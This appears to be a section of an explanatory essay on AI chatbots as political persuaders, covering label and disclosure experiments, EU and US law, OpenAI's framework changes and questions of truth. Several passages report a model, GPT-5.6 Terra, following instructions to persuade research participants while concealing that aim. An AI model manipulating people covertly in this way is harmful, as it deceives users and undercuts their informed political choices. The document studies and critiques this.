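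### Why does an AI label make no difference?

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written about one of four little-known policy issues, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. Older people, however, responded less favorably to the message when it was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as human-written.

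Some research seems to contradict this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. But people can judge an argument unpersuasive and still shift towards its conclusion, and Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in people's views directly.

Labels have the same result in live conversations, but a fuller disclosure works. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each participant discussed one of 60 policy issues with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which had instructions to persuade with facts and to hide that aim. The researchers varied only what participants saw on screen around the chat.

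| What participants saw | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the chatbot | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label and banner identifying the AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to one, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People who were told the chatbot's aim, which they had not known, argued back more in their own minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also stayed in the conversation slightly longer, so leaving early does not explain why the chatbot's effect on them was smaller.

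The disclosure told people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, how it would do so, and that it had been instructed to hide this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which of these facts mattered most. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that people may not need the details, since a general warning did about as well as one that revealed which side the model was arguing for. But a general warning applies to every chatbot, including those meant to give balanced answers. A notice of intent should do less damage to trust in those chatbots, because it applies only to the ones meant to argue for a side.

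Even a notice that a chatbot is meant to persuade doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. A health service that runs a chatbot to persuade parents to vaccinate their children would presumably also make it less effective by disclosing that aim.

### Who would have to disclose?

Soros wanted to name the people who use deceptive techniques, but an AI label identifies only the tool they use. A duty to disclose would have to fall mainly on the campaign that writes a chatbot's instructions, because it knows its own aim. The company that supplies the model may also be able to see and check the instructions.

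A campaign would have good reason to describe its aims vaguely. A chatbot that presents only the landlords' case might truthfully be labelled "This assistant provides information about housing." Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. Their notice to participants quoted the chatbot's real instructions, and a softened summary might have much less effect. Even an honest notice could become less effective, since people who see it every day may stop reading it.

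A foreign intelligence service won't comply with a disclosure rule. The rule is also hard to enforce against someone who runs an open model on his own computer, because no supplier can check what he has told it to do.

### Do voters punish lying politicians?

Voters often accept that a politician has said something false and support him anyway. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Americans corrections of misleading claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but did not change their opinions of him.

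In *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar* (2020), Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues gave people fact-checked statements by politicians from both parties. People's feelings towards a politician did not worsen when true and false statements were equally common, and worsened very slightly when the false ones greatly outnumbered the true ones. Voters may still care about honesty. Someone who thinks the other party would ruin the health service may decide that a few lies about crime are the lesser evil.

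Politicians may fear punishment by voters more than they need to. Before the 2012 American elections, Nyhan and Jason Reifler wrote to a random selection of state legislators, warning them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election. Fact-checkers and the press later questioned the accuracy of these legislators' statements less often than those of other legislators. Few legislators in either group were questioned in this way, so the result rests on a small number of cases. But it suggests that watchdogs can improve politicians' behaviour even if voters rarely punish false claims.

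### Whom can voters punish for a chatbot?

When a candidate lies in a televised speech, his opponents and the press hear it. A candidate's chatbot may lie to one voter in a private conversation and tell the next voter something else. If nobody else sees the first conversation, no fact-checker can correct the lie, and the candidate runs little risk.

Even a voter who catches the lie may not know whom to blame. If the chatbot belongs to an outside group, the candidate can say he had nothing to do with it. If it belongs to his own campaign, he can say the model made a mistake, which models often do. Students in the quiz experiments couldn't tell a model's mistakes from deliberate deception. If the client is a foreign government, voters can't remove it from office.

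Disclosure helps with this problem. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI label alone had no such effect. But participants knew from the start that a campaign was using the chatbot, and they gave opinions about penalties in a survey rather than deciding whether to abandon their party.

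They also felt little anger, averaging below 2 on a seven-point scale in every group. Learning that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim did not make them significantly angrier. Soros hoped to protect the public by "arousing resentment" against deceptive language, as he put it in the Taipei Times, but people seem able to resist a persuader without being angry with it. This is good for their judgement but may leave them with little desire to punish anyone.

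### European law

The European Union has gone furthest towards the new ground rules Soros wanted, with its AI Act and a separate regulation on political advertising.

| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: manipulation | A ban on AI that distorts people's decisions by subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques and is likely to cause significant harm | In force since 2 February 2025 |
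| AI Act: transparency | Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Stricter duties for some uses of AI, including systems intended to influence votes | Postponed |
| Political advertising regulation | Advertisements must carry a label and show who paid, how much, and which audience they target | Fully in force since 10 October 2025 |

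The ban on manipulation sounds like an answer to Soros, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only if four conditions hold. Someone must supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. And this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

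The last condition is the hardest to meet in politics. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a voter who supports the wrong transport policy has not obviously suffered any of these. A regulator could reply that the Commission also counts the number of people affected, and mentions elections as a setting where false information may have serious consequences. But the Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly because the fines are high. The German regulator's page *Prohibited practices* adds that authorities must assess each case separately and the guidelines are not binding.

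The Act also doesn't ban lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as being open about the system's aims and giving people relevant, accurate information. A chatbot that hides its aim doesn't fit this description, but the ban would apply only if all four conditions were met. Misleading people with true statements isn't automatically allowed, since the Commission points to consumer cases in which accurate information can mislead because of how a company presents it.

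The transparency rule is clearer, but the label it requires is roughly the one that made no difference in the British experiment. The law firm Abreu Advogados says this duty applies from 2 August 2026, a few days after that experiment ended. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, reports that the Commission adopted its final guidelines on transparency on 20 July and that amendments to the Act have postponed the high-risk rules. So the part of the Act that refers most directly to influencing votes does not yet apply.

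### Political advertisements in Europe

The advertising regulation comes closer to disclosing intent because it makes sponsors identify themselves. The European Commission launched a pilot version of a public database of online political advertisements on 12 October 2026, according to its *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Journalists and researchers will be able to look up who paid for an advertisement and how much they spent, which is the kind of information Soros's watchdogs would need.

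Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, though they recommend it as a model for rules that would. But the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) describes a broad definition of political advertising that applies in any medium, wherever the sponsor is based, so a court might decide that it includes a chatbot that a campaign pays for. Even then, a database of advertisements would reveal little about private conversations in which each voter hears something different.

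The regulation also had an unintended effect. Meta stopped carrying political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025, a decision that its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) blames on "unworkable requirements". Google had announced a similar withdrawal in November 2024. A Euronews opinion article (2025) argues that the regulation has unintended consequences for think tanks and charities as well as politicians. Small groups may have relied on advertisements for the attention that large parties can still get through the news.

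The withdrawal helps against AI persuasion because a European campaign can no longer use paid advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit people to talk to its chatbot, the way the American cost study recruited its participants. Since willing listeners are scarce, losing this channel may limit AI persuasion more than any label would.

### American state law

State laws on AI in American elections mostly cover fake images and recordings. By the end of 2025, more than two dozen states had rules on election deepfakes, and many of those rules require a disclaimer. They don't cover a chatbot that argues in plain text and never pretends to be a real person.

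California has a more relevant law, in force since 2019. It forbids using a bot online to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote. A campaign can comply by saying clearly that the bot is a bot. The law may stop the kind of false identity that AI accounts used on Reddit, but the experiments suggest that it won't make an openly artificial chatbot less persuasive.

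The American Constitution leaves less room for rules about truth. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content made with AI, finding that it violated freedom of speech. A rule that makes campaigns reveal their sponsors has a better chance in court than a ban on false political statements, because American courts have long accepted some disclosure rules for campaign spending.

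### What OpenAI changed in 2025

Developers can act and change their minds faster than legislators. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, its early plan for handling dangerous capabilities, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people.

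OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead handle persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating misuse, and relying on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the early 2025 version told models not to help with "the targeted manipulation of political views".

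OpenAI's new framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found its argument "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed out that the old framework's highest level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He accepted that society would have to deal with some of the problem, but did not think this excused OpenAI.

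The evidence since then partly supports each side. No published experiment shows anything close to that highest level, and most changes of opinion fade within months, so persuasion is seldom instantaneous and irreversible. But researchers can measure persuasion, and an election result stands even after voters return to their old opinions. Testing before release would also show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, while monitoring can show this only after people have started using it.

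OpenAI has since brought the risk back under the name "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, lists this among four serious risks. The framework sets levels of danger for the other three but not for manipulation, and calls the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI still prefers to monitor use after release. By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework in September 2025.

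Terms of use don't stop a model from arguing. More than a year after OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means, GPT-5.6 Terra followed instructions to promote political policies and conceal its purpose. OpenAI may treat academic research differently from a real campaign. Its investigators might have caught a campaign that did the same, but the protection would then depend on their noticing it.

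Training can set a firmer limit, as it apparently did for GPT-5.2, which usually refused to argue for conspiracy theories. Such a limit is harder to set for ordinary politics. A model can refuse to claim that the Moon landings were fake, but "the government should build more houses" is neither true nor false, and a model can argue for or against it with carefully chosen facts.

### Who decides what is true?

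Someone has to decide which claims are accurate before a developer can train a model to avoid inaccurate ones, or a regulator can fine the developer for deception. Popper distrusted this kind of authority. In the lecture *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance* (1960), he argued that no source of knowledge should be treated as the final authority, and that people should ask how to detect and eliminate error. He compared the search for the best source of knowledge to Plato's question of who should rule.

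Suppose chatbots had existed in early 2003, before the Iraq war, and their developers had trained them to follow the best official information in order to prevent manipulation. They would probably have told voters, falsely, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and might have refused to help anyone argue the opposite.

Models can make such mistakes without government pressure, as the debunking AI did when it denied that anyone had murdered Charlie Kirk. If every chatbot had made the same error and refused to repeat claims it judged false, many people would have had trouble learning about the murder from a chatbot.

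This is a serious objection to a single standard of truth, but it doesn't show that having no rules would be safer. Chatbot owners already influence which claims millions of people hear, and critics can at least challenge rules that are public. A rule about political chatbots would need safeguards like those of a court, where both sides can present evidence and a higher court can correct the verdict. The rule would also be safer if it applied only to claims that people can check, such as the date of an election or what a candidate said in a recorded speech.

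Rules about disclosure need much less authority. An inspector can check whether a campaign has described its chatbot honestly by comparing the instructions the campaign published with the ones it gave the model, without taking a position on political issues such as the minimum wage.
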